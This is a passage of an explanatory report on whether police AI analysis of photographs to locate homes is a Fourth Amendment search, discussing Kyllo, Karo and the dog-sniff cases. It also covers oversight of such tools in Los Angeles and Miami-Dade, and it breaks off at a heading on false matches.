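Florida's constitution has its own ban on unreasonable searches, which expressly covers the interception of private communications. But it requires state courts to interpret that ban in line with the US Supreme Court's decisions on the Fourth Amendment. *Chatrie* therefore applies in Miami-Dade under both constitutions, and Florida's judges can't use the state constitution to give people more protection on a point the Supreme Court has decided.

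Florida courts can act where the U.S. Supreme Court hasn't ruled. In *Smallwood v. State* (2013), a year before *Riley v. California*, the Florida Supreme Court held that an officer should have obtained a warrant before looking through the photographs on the phone of a man arrested for robbery. The rule for photographs on a seized phone is therefore as firm in Miami-Dade as in Los Angeles.

It is less certain that police in Florida need a warrant for photographs in cloud storage. Florida's statute on stored communications, in chapter 934 of its code, broadly follows the federal one and lacks many of CalECPA's safeguards. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, has also been less protective of customers whom a company has warned about inspections. In a 2003 case, federal agents asked Federal Express for a suspect's packages and opened them without a warrant. The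 court held that the suspect had no expectation of privacy because the shipping label said the company might inspect packages. Thacker found this reasoning unpersuasive in *Lowers*, but a Fourth Circuit judge can't overrule the Eleventh Circuit.

*Chatrie* has already unsettled the law there. The day after that decision, the Supreme Court vacated an Eleventh Circuit ruling on geofence warrants and sent the case back for reconsideration, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026). The 2003 decision still stands, and a prosecutor could argue that a cloud company's terms of service work like the shipping label. That argument would be risky, because Kagan gave little weight to users' agreement to Google's terms. A Miami-Dade detective who wants pictures from a private account would do better to get a warrant.

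## Whether analysing a photograph is itself a search

If a witness emailed the photograph to the detective in the living-room case, the detective holds it lawfully and may look at it for as long as he likes. The dispute is over whether he needs a warrant before using a program such as Raven to work out the address from it.

### Why police might not need a warrant

The argument for the police is that a detective who recognises the view from a window in a photograph is not conducting a search, and that a program doing the same thing may be faster but collects nothing new from the home. Nobody points a device at the house or goes near it, and the picture contains only what it did when the witness sent it. The result is only a street address, which the neighbours and the postal service already know.

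If running the program counts as a search, a court would also have to explain why brightening the picture, enlarging it or looking up a landmark visible through the window does not.

### Why they might need one

The opposing argument is that police who lawfully hold something aren't entitled to learn everything they can from it. Several courts, including the Fourth Circuit in *Lowers*, have accepted a version of this argument for digital files. JURIST's *Federal appeals court* (2021) describes a similar ruling about images that a San Diego task force had received. In December 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled against the FBI over files it had copied from a law professor, Daniel Richman, under warrants from 2019 and 2020. The website Wichita Liberty reported that the FBI had closed the original investigation in 2021 and then searched the files again in 2025 without a new warrant, which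 the judge found unconstitutional.

In July the D.C. Circuit (2026) assumed, without deciding, that an officer needed a warrant to view image files forwarded to him. It still ruled for the government, because the government had also obtained the files from an independent source.

These decisions give the resident limited help because they concerned files that officers had not yet seen or no longer had authority to look through, whereas the detective has already seen the whole photograph. She would have to show that the program reveals something about her home that looking at the picture does not. She could argue that the police already knew that a room somewhere contained certain medicines on a shelf and a certain religious picture on the wall, but learned from the query that the room was hers. That argument depends heavily on how a court reads *Kyllo*.

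### The thermal scan in *Kyllo*

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), William Elliott, an agent of the federal Department of the Interior, suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana in his home, part of a triplex in Florence, Oregon. Indoor growers typically use high-intensity lamps, which give off a lot of heat. At 3:20 a.m. on January 16, 1992, Elliott and another man scanned the triplex with a thermal imager, which shows warm surfaces as white and cool ones as black. The scan took only a few minutes, and they did it from a car across the street and from the street behind the triplex.

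The roof over Kyllo's garage and one side wall were hotter than the rest of his home, and much warmer than the neighbouring units. A magistrate issued a search warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and utility bills, and agents found more than 100 plants. The trial court refused to exclude the evidence. It found that the imager produced a crude picture, could not penetrate walls or windows, and had shown no people or activity inside.

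The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the scan was a search. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that police conduct a search when they use sense-enhancing technology to obtain "any information regarding the interior of the home" that they could not otherwise have obtained without physically entering. He qualified this with "at least where (as here)" the technology is not "in general public use". The aim was to preserve, despite new technology, the privacy from government that people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted.

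The government argued that the imager detected only heat leaving the outside of the house. Scalia answered that the microphone in *Katz* also picked up only sound that reached the outside of the phone booth. The government also said that the scan had revealed nothing intimate. Scalia replied that in the home "all details are intimate details", so an officer who opens the front door a crack and sees only the hall rug has still searched the house. He added that a rule limited to intimate details would be unworkable, because even a crude imager might show when "the lady of the house" takes her nightly sauna, and officers can't know in advance what a scan will pick up.

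This part of the ruling would stop police from defending a Raven query by arguing that the photograph showed only an ordinary room. But the Court sent Kyllo's case back for the trial court to decide whether the tips and utility bills would have justified the warrant without the scan. Similarly, a warrant obtained after an unlawful Raven query might still be valid if the detective had enough other evidence for the address.

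### Whether an inference can be a search

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, distinguished "through-the-wall surveillance", which gives police direct access to a private space, from conclusions they draw about that space from outside. Any passer-by might notice snow melting faster on one roof than on the next. Elliott had measured heat on the outside of a building and inferred what was probably happening inside, and Stevens thought it "quite absurd" to call that inference a search. He imagined an officer with an infrared camera who sees a man carry a pizza into a house at night and concludes that somebody inside likes pizza. Stevens complained that the majority's rule would make this a search of the home.

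Scalia called it "extraordinary" to suggest that learning something by inference could never be a search. He pointed out that even wall-penetrating radar produces data that somebody has to interpret. The idea that inference "insulates a search" was also "blatantly contrary" to *United States v. Karo*, he wrote. In that earlier case, agents had inferred from a radio signal that a can of ether was in a house, and the Court had found an unlawful search.

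The two justices continued the argument in footnotes, which matter more for photographs than the main text does. Stevens protested that Scalia had misread him. He meant that an inference can't itself be a search, and that the unlawful act in *Karo* was monitoring the signal, not drawing inferences from it. Scalia answered, rather sarcastically, that if Stevens meant only that an inference is not a search, "we certainly agree". The search in *Kyllo* was the measurement of heat coming from the house.

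All nine justices therefore accepted that an inference alone is not a search. This is the most useful passage in the case for the police, because a program that analyses an existing photograph doesn't measure anything coming from the house. Only the camera recorded the room, and the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply to a private person's use of a camera.

Whether the footnotes cover software is less certain. Stevens was defending the "thought processes" of officers. People have a rough idea of what a shrewd stranger could work out from a picture of their kitchen, but they may have no idea what a program could detect in it. If Raven can find an address that no human examiner could, calling its output an inference doesn't answer Scalia's concern about technology eroding the privacy of the home. The fact that a patient detective might have found the same house by hand isn't a complete answer either.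 Scalia observed that police could learn how many people live in a house by watching it for a year, but that this wouldn't entitle them to break in and count.

A court might also doubt that analysis escapes the Fourth Amendment just because a machine performs it. *Is Non-Governmental AI Searching a Private Search?*, an article from the police-training company Lexipol, discusses a case in which Snapchat's software had identified a user's video as illegal before an officer watched it. The defendant, Gasper, argued that only a human could have conducted the earlier private search. The court disagreed, which helped the police because they had merely repeated the company's search. But if a company's automated scan can count as a search, police will find it harder to argue that their own automated analysis can't be one.

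### A known room and an unknown address

In Kyllo, the agents learned about the interior of a home whose address they already knew. The detective can already see the interior and is trying to find the address. Scalia's test, read literally, doesn't cover this, since an address is not information about the inside of a home. The detective got the interior details from a picture he lawfully holds, and anyone can read a house number from the street.

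The resident answers that police learn that these objects are inside this house when they put the two together. The best support is *United States v. Karo* (1984), where the agents also knew what they were looking for but did not know which building it was in.

In August 1980 the Drug Enforcement Administration learned that James Karo and two other men had ordered 50 gallons of ether from an informant in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The informant said the men wanted it to extract cocaine from imported clothing. With the informant's consent, agents put a can containing a beeper, a small radio transmitter, into the shipment. Over the next months they followed the ether to three houses, two storage facilities and finally a rented house in Taos. There they kept their distance to avoid being seen, but they could tell from the beeper that the can was inside. They included this in their warrant application,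 searched the house and seized cocaine.

The Supreme Court held that monitoring the beeper inside the house was a search. Justice Byron White reasoned that an agent who secretly entered the house to check on the can would clearly have needed a warrant, and that using a device to get the same information was no different. The monitoring was less intrusive than a full search, but it revealed "a critical fact about the interior of the premises". The agents had supplied the can themselves, so its location was almost all they had left to learn about it. Seven justices, including Stevens, supported this part of the opinion.

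At the second storage facility, the beeper showed only that the ether was somewhere in the warehouse, and agents found the right locker by smell while walking through the public areas. The Court held that this was not a search of the locker, but said it would have decided otherwise if the beeper had identified the locker. If a court applied this reasoning to photographs, a program would raise little difficulty by naming a neighbourhood or a large block of flats, but much more by naming the flat. Officers who knew only the neighbourhood or block could try to find the home by walking around the area.

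*Karo* still differs from the living-room case in two ways. The beeper was a government device transmitting from inside the house, while the photograph is a record somebody else made. Agents also checked the beeper more than once, so they knew the can was still there when they applied for the warrant, whereas a photograph shows the room only on the day it was taken, and the stolen painting may have been moved since.

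How the police got the picture also matters. White wrote that a homeowner takes the risk that a guest will cooperate with the government, but not the risk that agents have secretly bugged the guest. A guest who volunteers a photograph is cooperating, and could probably have volunteered the address too. The resident has a better case if the picture came from someone who never knew where the room was, because then no one entitled to disclose the address has done so.

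Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, would have protected residents less. She thought people who let a guest bring a closed container into their home give up any expectation of privacy in its movements, unless they own or control it. By analogy, a resident with no rights in a guest's photograph could not object to what police did with it. The majority instead protected those with a privacy interest in the house, a rule more helpful to a person whose living room appears in someone else's photograph.

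Most courts would probably hold that analysing a single photograph is not a search, because the police receive nothing from the house during the analysis. *Karo* makes the question closer than the footnotes in *Kyllo* suggest, particularly if the picture was never public and the program produces an exact address.

#### Searches that start from a picture

The reversal may also matter because a search that starts from a picture singles out no home in advance and may have to consider many, whereas the agents in *Kyllo* had singled out a home before they scanned it. *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026), an opinion article in The Regulatory Review, uses the term "reverse searches" for techniques that start with something like a place or an image and work back to a person through data about a whole population. The geofence in *Chatrie* was a reverse search in this sense.

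It is unknown whether Raven compares each photograph with a collection of pictures of other people's rooms. If it does, every query involves homes with no connection to the crime. Their occupants would have little to object to if the pictures came from public property listings, but much more if they came from private accounts.

#### Whether a magistrate could authorise the analysis

If the analysis is a search, police might say that the particularity rule makes a warrant impossible, because they don't yet know what place to name. The government made this argument in *Karo*. White answered that it would be enough for agents to describe the object that would carry the beeper, their reasons for using it and how long they wanted to monitor it.

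A detective could do much the same by attaching the photograph and explaining why knowing where it was taken would help solve the crime. The warrant would let him run the program but not enter the house. The Court left open whether something less than probable cause might be enough for a beeper warrant, so the standard for a photograph would also be open to argument.

### Two cases about police dogs

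The Court has also had to decide when a dog sniff counts as a search. The question is similar because police can learn hidden facts from a sniff without opening anything.

In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), a state trooper stopped a driver for speeding. While the trooper wrote a warning ticket, another walked a drug-detection dog around the car. The dog alerted at the boot, where officers found marijuana. Stevens, writing for a majority of six, held that the sniff was not a search because a well-trained dog reveals only the presence of a substance that nobody may lawfully possess. He distinguished *Kyllo* because the thermal imager in that case could also detect lawful activity.

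Police could not easily bring Raven within this rule, because living at an address is lawful and the program would reveal an innocent person's address as readily as a thief's. Stevens relied on an earlier decision in which the Court upheld a chemical test of a substance that had fallen out of a parcel, because that test, too, could show only whether the substance was contraband. The Court would hardly have needed that reason if police were free to run any test they liked on a thing they lawfully held. This supports the resident's case but does not settle it, since the Court was not asked about photographs.

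Justice David Souter dissented in *Caballes*. "The infallible dog", he wrote, "is a creature of legal fiction", and he cited a study in which dogs in artificial tests gave false alerts between 12.5% and 60% of the time. He would have treated the sniff as a search because police use it to justify a fuller search. Police can use an address from Raven in the same way, but the majority did not accept that this use was enough to make a technique a search.

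The other case, *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), came from Miami-Dade. Detective William Pedraja of the county police had an unverified tip that Joelis Jardines was growing marijuana at home. A month later he watched the house for 15 minutes but saw nothing because the blinds were drawn. A second detective then led a drug-detection dog to the front porch, where it sniffed the base of the door and sat down to signal that it smelled drugs. Officers obtained a warrant the same day and found marijuana plants.

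The Supreme Court held 5–4 that bringing a drug-sniffing dog onto Jardines's porch was a search. Scalia treated the porch as part of the home and wrote that visitors have implied permission to walk up and knock, but not to explore the porch with a trained dog. Since the officers had physically intruded, he saw no need to ask what privacy Jardines could reasonably expect. This reasoning does little to show that analysing a photograph is a search, because a detective running a program at his desk does not physically intrude on the home. Brookings' *Supreme Court finds the use of a drug sniffing dog* notes that the majority did not say what would have happened if police had used the dog, or an electronic sensor, from the public sidewalk.

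In *Florida v. Jardines*, Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, thought that *Kyllo* already decided the case, because police had learned about the inside of a home by using a trained drug dog, a specialised device that the public doesn't generally use. Justice Samuel Alito replied for the four dissenters that reasonable people know that smells drift from their houses to places where a dog may detect them. He would probably say something similar about a photograph that has left the house. Kagan's reasoning is more favourable to the resident, but it also concerned a device that police had brought to the home.

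### If the public can buy the same tool

Scalia's phrase "general public use" makes the answer depend partly on how widely the public uses the technology. The phrase draws on an earlier case in which police flew over a fenced back garden at 1,000 feet and saw marijuana. The Court found no search, partly because private and commercial flights were routine and anyone on board could have looked down.

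Stevens thought the "general public use" part of the Kyllo test "somewhat perverse", because its protection seems to disappear as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get, just when the threat to privacy grows. He also complained that the majority had not said how much use was enough. Manufacturers had made close to a thousand units of the imager used on Kyllo's house and several thousand of an earlier model, and anyone could rent one by calling a toll-free number. Scalia was nevertheless quite confident that thermal imaging was not routine, and declined to reconsider the test.

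A product can therefore be on sale to everybody without being in general public use. It isn't publicly known whether ordinary people can buy Raven. If only police can, this part of the test favours the resident. If locating rooms from photographs became as routine as looking up a phone number, police would argue that anyone who shares a photograph taken at home must expect strangers to find the home. Scalia's words "at least where" would still allow a court to find a search, but no majority opinion in these cases goes that far.

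Courts would also have to decide whether a public app and a police program count as the same tool. Kagan compared a police dog with the neighbour's poodle, and thought that people's familiarity with pets had no bearing on what a trained dog could do. By the same reasoning, the popularity of an app that guesses which country a photograph was taken in would not mean that a police program that identifies the flat is in general public use.

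### What courts have said about AI

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a May briefing for Congress, describes the case law on AI and surveillance as in its "nascency". It reports no ruling on whether police may use AI to analyse a photograph they lawfully hold. But it covers only chatbot records and AI-assisted surveillance, so such a ruling could exist without being mentioned there.

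The closest decisions it describes concern cameras that read number plates. Federal courts have generally rejected challenges to them, often because drivers display their plates in plain view. One trial judge asked whether, and when, linking such images to a larger network or enhancing them with AI might produce a different result. A federal appeals court that accepted footage from a camera on a pole warned that combining such cameras with facial recognition or AI could reveal far more about a person's life. The Fourth Circuit went further and ruled against an aerial programme that recorded much of Baltimore for 12 hours a day.

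The judges in these cases were worried about the accumulation of information. If officers ran every indoor picture from a suspect's phone through Raven, they might learn where the suspect's friends, relatives and lovers live. A court would have much better reason to call that a search than it would for a single query about one living room.

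## Who approves and checks police technology in Los Angeles and Miami-Dade

Courts usually consider a police tool only after officers have used it on someone. Local officials can act much earlier, by keeping the tool out of a department or setting rules for its use. In Los Angeles, an appointed civilian board is supposed to decide in public whether to allow a tool and on what terms, and the elected City Council can overturn its decision. In Miami-Dade, the decision belongs almost entirely to the elected sheriff.

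### The Police Commission in Los Angeles

A civilian board, the Board of Police Commissioners, heads the LAPD. The mayor appoints its five members, and it is usually called the Police Commission. The Commission has its own investigator, the Inspector General, who reports to it and is outside the police chief's chain of command, according to the LAPD's *Office of the Inspector General*.

In 2022 the Commission unanimously adopted rules for both new police technology and tools already in use, according to *Police Commission Sets New Rules for LAPD's Use of Surveillance Tech*, a Los Angeles Times report. Before deploying a type of technology, the LAPD must submit a detailed proposal explaining whether the tool will collect data on people, how long the department will keep the data, how the tool might infringe privacy or civil rights, and what will prevent misuse. The Commission discusses the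 proposal in public and then votes. The department must also train officers in the technology's limits and report every year on whether it has followed the rules.

A program that finds homes from photographs seems to fall well within these rules. If the LAPD uses Raven, there should be a written proposal and a public vote, but neither has been confirmed. The rules apply to deploying a tool as well as buying one, so any officers who tried Raven for free on real cases would arguably have needed approval too.

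The rules exempt "court authorized technologies" such as wiretaps and GPS trackers. Commissioner Dale Bonner worried that this exemption was too broad, and that the department might defend a troubling tool by citing a three-year-old court order. If a magistrate authorised a detective to analyse one photograph with Raven, the LAPD might claim the exemption for the whole program. A warrant covers only one search, so it would be a poor reason to skip the Commission's vote.

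Several campaign groups opposed the 2022 rules altogether. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition said they gave the police "a free license". Mohammad Tajsar of the ACLU of Southern California said his organisation had once supported civilian boards for police technology but had concluded that no rules could meaningfully limit the LAPD's use of such invasive tools. One commenter told the Los Angeles Police Commission (2022) that residents at public meetings had widely rejected drones, number-plate readers and facial recognition, and that the LAPD had adopted them all anyway. Michel Moore, then the police chief, said the safeguards were among the strongest in the country.

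Earlier events gave the critics some support. Officers had used facial recognition software about 32,000 times while the department denied using it. A few detectives had also used Clearview, a commercial program that searches billions of photographs copied from the internet. The Commission restricted facial recognition in 2021, but only after the Los Angeles Times uncovered the 32,000 searches. Trained officers may now use only a county system that compares a suspect's face with police mugshots.

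Commissioners can also feel pressure to loosen rules. In 2025 they allowed the LAPD to send drones to emergency calls ahead of officers. In the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD allowed to use drones as ‘first responders’ under new program* (2025), Commissioner Rasha Gerges Shields, who had helped draft the new policy, called the old one understandably "very restrictive" for an unproven technology, but said it had left the department "behind the times". Another commissioner, Teresa Sanchez Gordon, was more sceptical, and the Commission asked for a progress report within six months.

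### The City Council's veto

Under the city charter, a Commission decision becomes final after the Council has held five regular meetings, unless two-thirds of the Council, or ten of its 15 members, votes to review it before then. Vetoing the decision also takes ten votes. In June 2026, a motion before the Los Angeles City Council (2026) proposed asking voters in November to replace the five meetings with 15 calendar days.

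The Council came within one vote of using this power in October 2026, the month police use of Raven became public. The Commission had approved a three-month trial of number-plate cameras on streetlights in the west San Fernando Valley. Axon, a police equipment company, would supply the cameras at no cost to the city. The Council took up the decision, and *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026) reported that a Council committee favoured a veto.

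According to *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026), Councilman Hugo Soto-Martinez wanted three safeguards first: an independent audit of how the LAPD and outside agencies had used plate data, Commission oversight of data sharing, and tighter limits on how many LAPD staff could use the system. Councilwoman Traci Park replied that the cameras don't identify drivers or use facial recognition, and that the LAPD needed the technology because it was struggling to recruit and keep officers. Councilwoman Eunisses Hernandez said the oversight policies officials had promised did not exist, and that more surveillance could put immigrant families at risk.

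The Council voted nine to six to send the trial back, but nine votes were too few to block it, so it went ahead. John Lee, who supported it, asked the Commission to audit the results before expanding the trial.

The Council can veto only decisions the Commission has made, so it would have nothing to veto if the LAPD started using Raven without asking the Commission. The Council also adopts the city's budget and could refuse to fund a contract, but it could not stop a free trial that way.

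On November 6 the Council unanimously asked city departments to recommend a single data privacy policy covering AI and other technologies. The request's sponsor, Monica Rodriguez, had voted against the veto ten days earlier. *LA Council Seeks Citywide Data Privacy Policy* (2026) quotes her as saying that departments could not go on "operating under different standards". The recommendations are to cover prohibited uses, audits and public accountability. If the Council adopts them, they could govern Raven even without a separate vote on the tool.

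All of this applies to the LAPD. If the agency using Raven is the county sheriff's department, neither the Commission nor the Council has authority over it.

### What the Inspector General found

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (July 2026), which covers number-plate readers, gives the most detailed picture of how oversight works in practice in Los Angeles. It found that the LAPD used three vendors but lacked formal agreements for some of their services. About 1,500 police cars had Axon cameras, and officers searched the data through an application from another company, Flock Safety. No written agreement covered how Flock should secure the data, so the Inspector General could not establish what access Flock had. The department could not produce the contracts when he asked for them.

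Flock had also lent the LAPD 50 cameras in Pacific Palisades after the January 2025 fire. The chief had signed the loan memorandum, but the City Attorney's signature line was blank. The Commission ordinarily considers even very small gifts, such as a donated venue for a staff holiday party, worth $1,000 (Los Angeles Police Commission, 2025). A free loan of surveillance equipment deserves at least as much attention.

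The Inspector General recommended that the Commission approve every agreement with a plate-reader vendor, even when no money changes hands. This recommendation is the most relevant to Raven, because a free software trial creates the same gap in approval. However, it covers only plate readers.

Checks after approval were also weak. LAPD policy called for periodic audits of who used the plate data and why, but the department's Audit Division had produced only one report, in 2022, though technology staff reviewed search terms every month. The Inspector General asked for annual audits and noted that California's State Auditor had told the LAPD six years earlier, in 2020, to put data safeguards in its vendor contracts.

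The review had some effect. The day after it was dated, the LAPD announced that it had stopped working with Flock, and three days later the Commission backed suspending the company's cameras pending more oversight and public input, as *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026) reported. Earlier political pressure also contributed. In May, Los Angeles Council District 14's *Councilmember Ysabel Jurado Moves to Stop the Expansion of Flock Safety Technology* (2026) had announced a motion urging the Commission not to sign anything new with Flock.

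The Inspector General also tried to measure what the cameras achieved. They recorded more than 210 million plates in August and September 2025. Alerts inside police cars led officers to recover stolen vehicles in 337 cases and make 74 arrests. But the LAPD did not fully or accurately record what officers did after an alert, so it is hard to judge whether the system is worth having. To show Raven's value, a department would need to record the outcome of each query from the beginning.

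### Whether AB 481 covers analysis software

Since 2022, a California law, AB 481, has required a public vote on some police equipment. The law covers "military equipment", a term that includes drones and tear gas whether or not they came from the armed forces.

The California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 “Military Equipment” Use Policies* (2024) explains the procedure. A police department writes a policy for the equipment and posts it online at least 30 days before a public hearing. Its governing body must then approve the policy by ordinance before the department seeks funds for the equipment, buys it, borrows it or accepts it as a gift. The governing body may approve only if it finds that:

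- no reasonable alternative would achieve the same safety for officers and civilians;
- the policy will protect the public's welfare, safety and rights;
- any purchase is reasonably cost-effective compared with the alternatives;
- past use followed the policy then in force, or the department has corrected any failures.

Each year the department must publish a report on how it used the equipment, what complaints it received and what the equipment cost. It must hold a public meeting on the report, and the governing body must vote on whether to renew its approval. In Los Angeles, the Police Commission approved the first policy in August 2022, and the City Council adopted it through *Ordinance No. 187603* (2022). For the county sheriff, the governing body is the elected Board of Supervisors.

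The legislature amended the definition of military equipment in 2024 through AB 2546. The law had named two products by brand, the Taser Shockwave and the Long Range Acoustic Device. According to the law firm LCW, the amendment replaced the brand names with general descriptions that cover similar devices from any maker. It took effect on January 1, 2025, and did not add software to the definition.

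The current definition, which FindLaw reproduces, has 14 categories of specific equipment, including armoured vehicles, battering rams, large-calibre firearms and water cannons. None of them describes a program that analyses photographs. A fifteenth category covers "any other equipment" that a governing body decides needs more oversight, so the Los Angeles City Council could try to add Raven.

The LAPD could reply that software isn't equipment. It could also rely on the last part of the definition, which excludes "general equipment" that the Defense Logistics Agency, the US military's supply agency, has not listed as prohibited or controlled. A commercial program would probably not be on that list. The Council could answer that a specialised police tool is hardly general equipment, and that reading the exclusion broadly would leave the Council almost nothing to add under the fifteenth category.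 The Council has the better argument about the exclusion, but the wording leaves real doubt.

Raven is therefore very probably outside AB 481 unless the Council adds it, and perhaps even if it does. The law's tests would also fit Raven awkwardly. A council can ask whether a foam-bullet launcher has a safer alternative, but the main questions about Raven concern accuracy and privacy.

#### The LAPD's record under the law

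AB 481 still gives evidence of how the LAPD behaves when a law requires public reporting. The *Audit* by the Los Angeles City Controller, the city's elected auditor, found that the department was not fully complying. It also found that the LAPD did not effectively track items such as grenades and tear gas, or detail when, why and how officers had used military equipment. Other California agencies did better. The Controller recommended an accurate inventory, fuller disclosure of use, and better ways for the public to influence policy.

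A report can also omit police activity because of how the department defines its terms. AFSC (2025), a Quaker organisation that campaigns against militarised policing, pointed out that the LAPD leaves out "deployment", meaning the display of equipment in public. If the department reported on Raven similarly, it might count only the queries that produced an address, and readers would not learn how many homes officers had tried and failed to find.

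Some agencies publish nothing at all. AFSC (2026) found no military equipment report posted by several county sheriffs, including those in Fresno and Riverside.

The annual vote forces elected officials to take a public position. In December 2025, the Los Angeles City Council voted 8–4 to let the LAPD keep foam-bullet launchers and tear gas (Farzan, 2025). Soto-Martinez had proposed banning both after officers used such weapons against journalists and protesters that summer. Police chief Jim McDonnell told the Council that losing them would leave officers with fewer options short of deadly force.

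### Miami-Dade's elected sheriff

Miami-Dade has no equivalent of the Police Commission. Rosanna Cordero-Stutz, the sheriff since the January 2025 handover, answers to the voters. A transition agreement with Miami-Dade County places her employees under her "sole direction and control". She can adopt a tool, refuse it or write rules for it without asking the county commission, the elected body that governs the county.

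County politicians had foreseen this loss of control. In 2022 the commission voted 9–4 to keep the county police under the mayor and leave the future sheriff with a smaller force, according to the Miami Herald's *A new sheriff is coming* (2022). Commissioner Raquel Regalado argued that otherwise residents outside the county's cities would "have no recourse" when they complained to her about policing, because she would have to send them to the sheriff. Florida's sheriffs' association threatened to sue, and the plan failed. Residents who are unhappy about Raven are now in much the same position Regalado described.

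The commission's main power is over money. The sheriff must submit a proposed budget by May 1 each year, and the commission decides how much to provide. She can't commit the commission to payments in future years, so a multi-year lease or financing deal must allow for the money stopping. She must also return any money left unspent at the end of the year.

But a sheriff who dislikes the commission's budget decision can appeal to the state Cabinet, which includes the governor. The budget is also a poor way to control one program. The county police cost $815 million a year in 2022, and even a $1 million software contract would have been about 0.1% of that. Florida law also protects sheriffs' independence in buying supplies and equipment, so commissioners who cut the budget by the price of Raven could not stop the sheriff from paying for it with other money.

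The county handles purchasing and information technology for the sheriff until September 2028. County staff may therefore process a contract for Raven, which would leave a record in their files, but this doesn't give them authority to reject the tool. The transition agreement transferred lists of existing contracts and software licences to the sheriff. If the old county police bought Raven, it might appear on one of those lists.

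Spending has an outside check because, according to Miami-Dade County, the county's auditor is another independently elected official, the Clerk of the Court and Comptroller. An audit of spending could show what Raven cost, but much less about whether deputies used it properly.

### HB 601 and the end of the Independent Civilian Panel

Until 2024, Miami-Dade also had a 13-member Independent Civilian Panel that reviewed complaints against the county police. It could not approve equipment, but it could learn how officers behaved. *Police Oversight in Florida Is Already Weak* (Sabino, 2024) describes how a complaint about an allegedly illegal search led the panel to examine a large sample of other complaints. The panel found that the police had processed some of them without anyone looking at them, and the department agreed to make changes.

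The Florida Legislature's *HB 601* (2024) ended that work. Since July 1, 2024, it has barred local governments from passing or enforcing ordinances on civilian oversight of police misconduct investigations. A sheriff may, but doesn't have to, appoint a board of three to seven people, including a retired law enforcement officer, to review the office's policies and procedures.

Its supporters wanted the same procedure for every officer in the state. Representative Wyman Duggan, a sponsor, argued that civilian panels had no common standards or required qualifications, threatened officers' right to a fair process, and made it harder to recruit and keep police. Senator Blaise Ingoglia, who also sponsored the bill, said civilians could usefully discuss policies on matters such as chokeholds but should stay away from specific incidents.

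Opponents answered that the panels posed little danger to officers, since they could not discipline anyone. Florida's Supreme Court had ruled in 2017 that such panels could not compel officers to appear. Ursula Price, who ran the Miami-Dade panel, also rejected Ingoglia's distinction between policies and incidents. "We use individual complaints as data", she said. Her panel's work supports her, because it found a general problem by looking into one case.

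After the law took effect, at least 15 of about 20 civilian boards in Florida closed or suspended their work, according to WLRN's *Civilian police oversight in Florida crumbles after new law kicks in*. They included the county's Independent Civilian Panel and a separate panel in the city of Miami. The ACLU of Florida thought many of these closures were unnecessary because, in its view, a board that only comments on finished investigations neither investigates nor oversees them. Tampa's city attorney disagreed and said she knew of nobody in the state who read the law differently than she did.

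In Tampa, the police chief's new advisory panel meets every three months instead of monthly, and nobody records its meetings. It evaluates policies and no longer reviews closed cases. A similar board in Miami-Dade could examine written rules for Raven, but the sheriff would choose its members. It probably couldn't review a complaint that a deputy had used Raven to find a former partner's new home.

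The main obstacle to a public vote on Raven in Miami-Dade is the sheriff's independence rather than HB 601, which deals with complaints about officers and does not mention the purchase of technology.

### Surveillance oversight ordinances

Some places have written public approval of police technology into local law. NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by a national association of criminal defence lawyers, describes the usual features of these surveillance oversight ordinances. Applied to a tool like Raven, the process would work roughly as follows:

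1. **Impact report.** The police explain what the tool does, what it costs and how it might affect residents' rights.
2. **Use policy.** They propose rules on who may use it, for which crimes, and what happens to the photographs and results.
3. **Public hearing.** Residents comment on the proposal. San Diego requires community meetings, while Oakland first sends proposals to a privacy commission.
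4. **Vote.** The elected council approves or rejects the tool. New York City is an exception, since it requires public comment but no council vote.
5. **Annual report.** The police publish details of how they used the tool.
6. **Remedies.** In several places residents can sue over violations. In New Orleans and in Lawrence and Somerville, Massachusetts, courts can also exclude evidence.

The last step matters because a council may be reluctant to punish its own police department. A right to sue lets a resident enforce the law when the council won't. Excluding evidence gives detectives a reason to follow the law in the cases they care about most.

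Whether an ordinance covers Raven also depends on how it defines surveillance technology. A definition limited to devices that collect information might exclude Raven, which analyses a picture somebody else took.

Neither Los Angeles nor Miami-Dade is on NACDL's 2021 list of 19 places. Los Angeles almost certainly still has no such ordinance. The Police Commission's 2022 rules contain most of the same steps, but appointed commissioners cast the votes, and the Council was still asking for a basic data policy in November 2026. Miami-Dade appears to have no ordinance either, though the evidence is mainly its absence from the 2021 list. Even if the county commission passed one, the sheriff could argue that it interfered with her independence.

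### How well public approval works

There is little direct evidence on whether these ordinances change what police do. Several local governments cancelled or announced an end to their contracts with Flock in 2025 and 2026 after reports that federal agencies could reach local plate data. Of the six examples the Los Angeles Inspector General gave, only Santa Clara County is on NACDL's list. Elected officials in the other five acted without such an ordinance, so public concern about the data may have mattered more than the procedure.

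AB 481 is probably the best guide to how a surveillance ordinance would work, because it also combines a written policy, a public vote and an annual report. It has led to real debates and recorded votes in Los Angeles. But some reports have been incomplete, and some sheriffs have ignored parts of the law. A surveillance ordinance would very likely have the same problems unless somebody outside the department checked the figures.

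Police and their supporters object that approval takes time and that limits deprive them of useful tools. McDonnell warned the Council about the city's legal liability and officers' safety, and urged members not to be swayed by "the loud voices of a relative few". Those arguments are stronger for equipment that officers need in a confrontation than for a program that a detective uses at a desk. The concern about time is more serious. Few people would want detectives looking for a kidnapped child to wait months for a council vote. An ordinance could allow emergency queries, provided the police reported them publicly soon afterwards.

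## Wrong results and misuse by officers

The public doesn't know how often Raven gives a wrong address, or whether any officer has misused it. Police have used facial recognition and number-plate readers for much longer, and both have documented failures. Those failures help show how police treat a computer's answer and what some officers do when they can look people up unnoticed, but they can't show how well Raven performs, because locating a room is a different task from matching a face or reading a plate.

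### How a false match becomes an arrest

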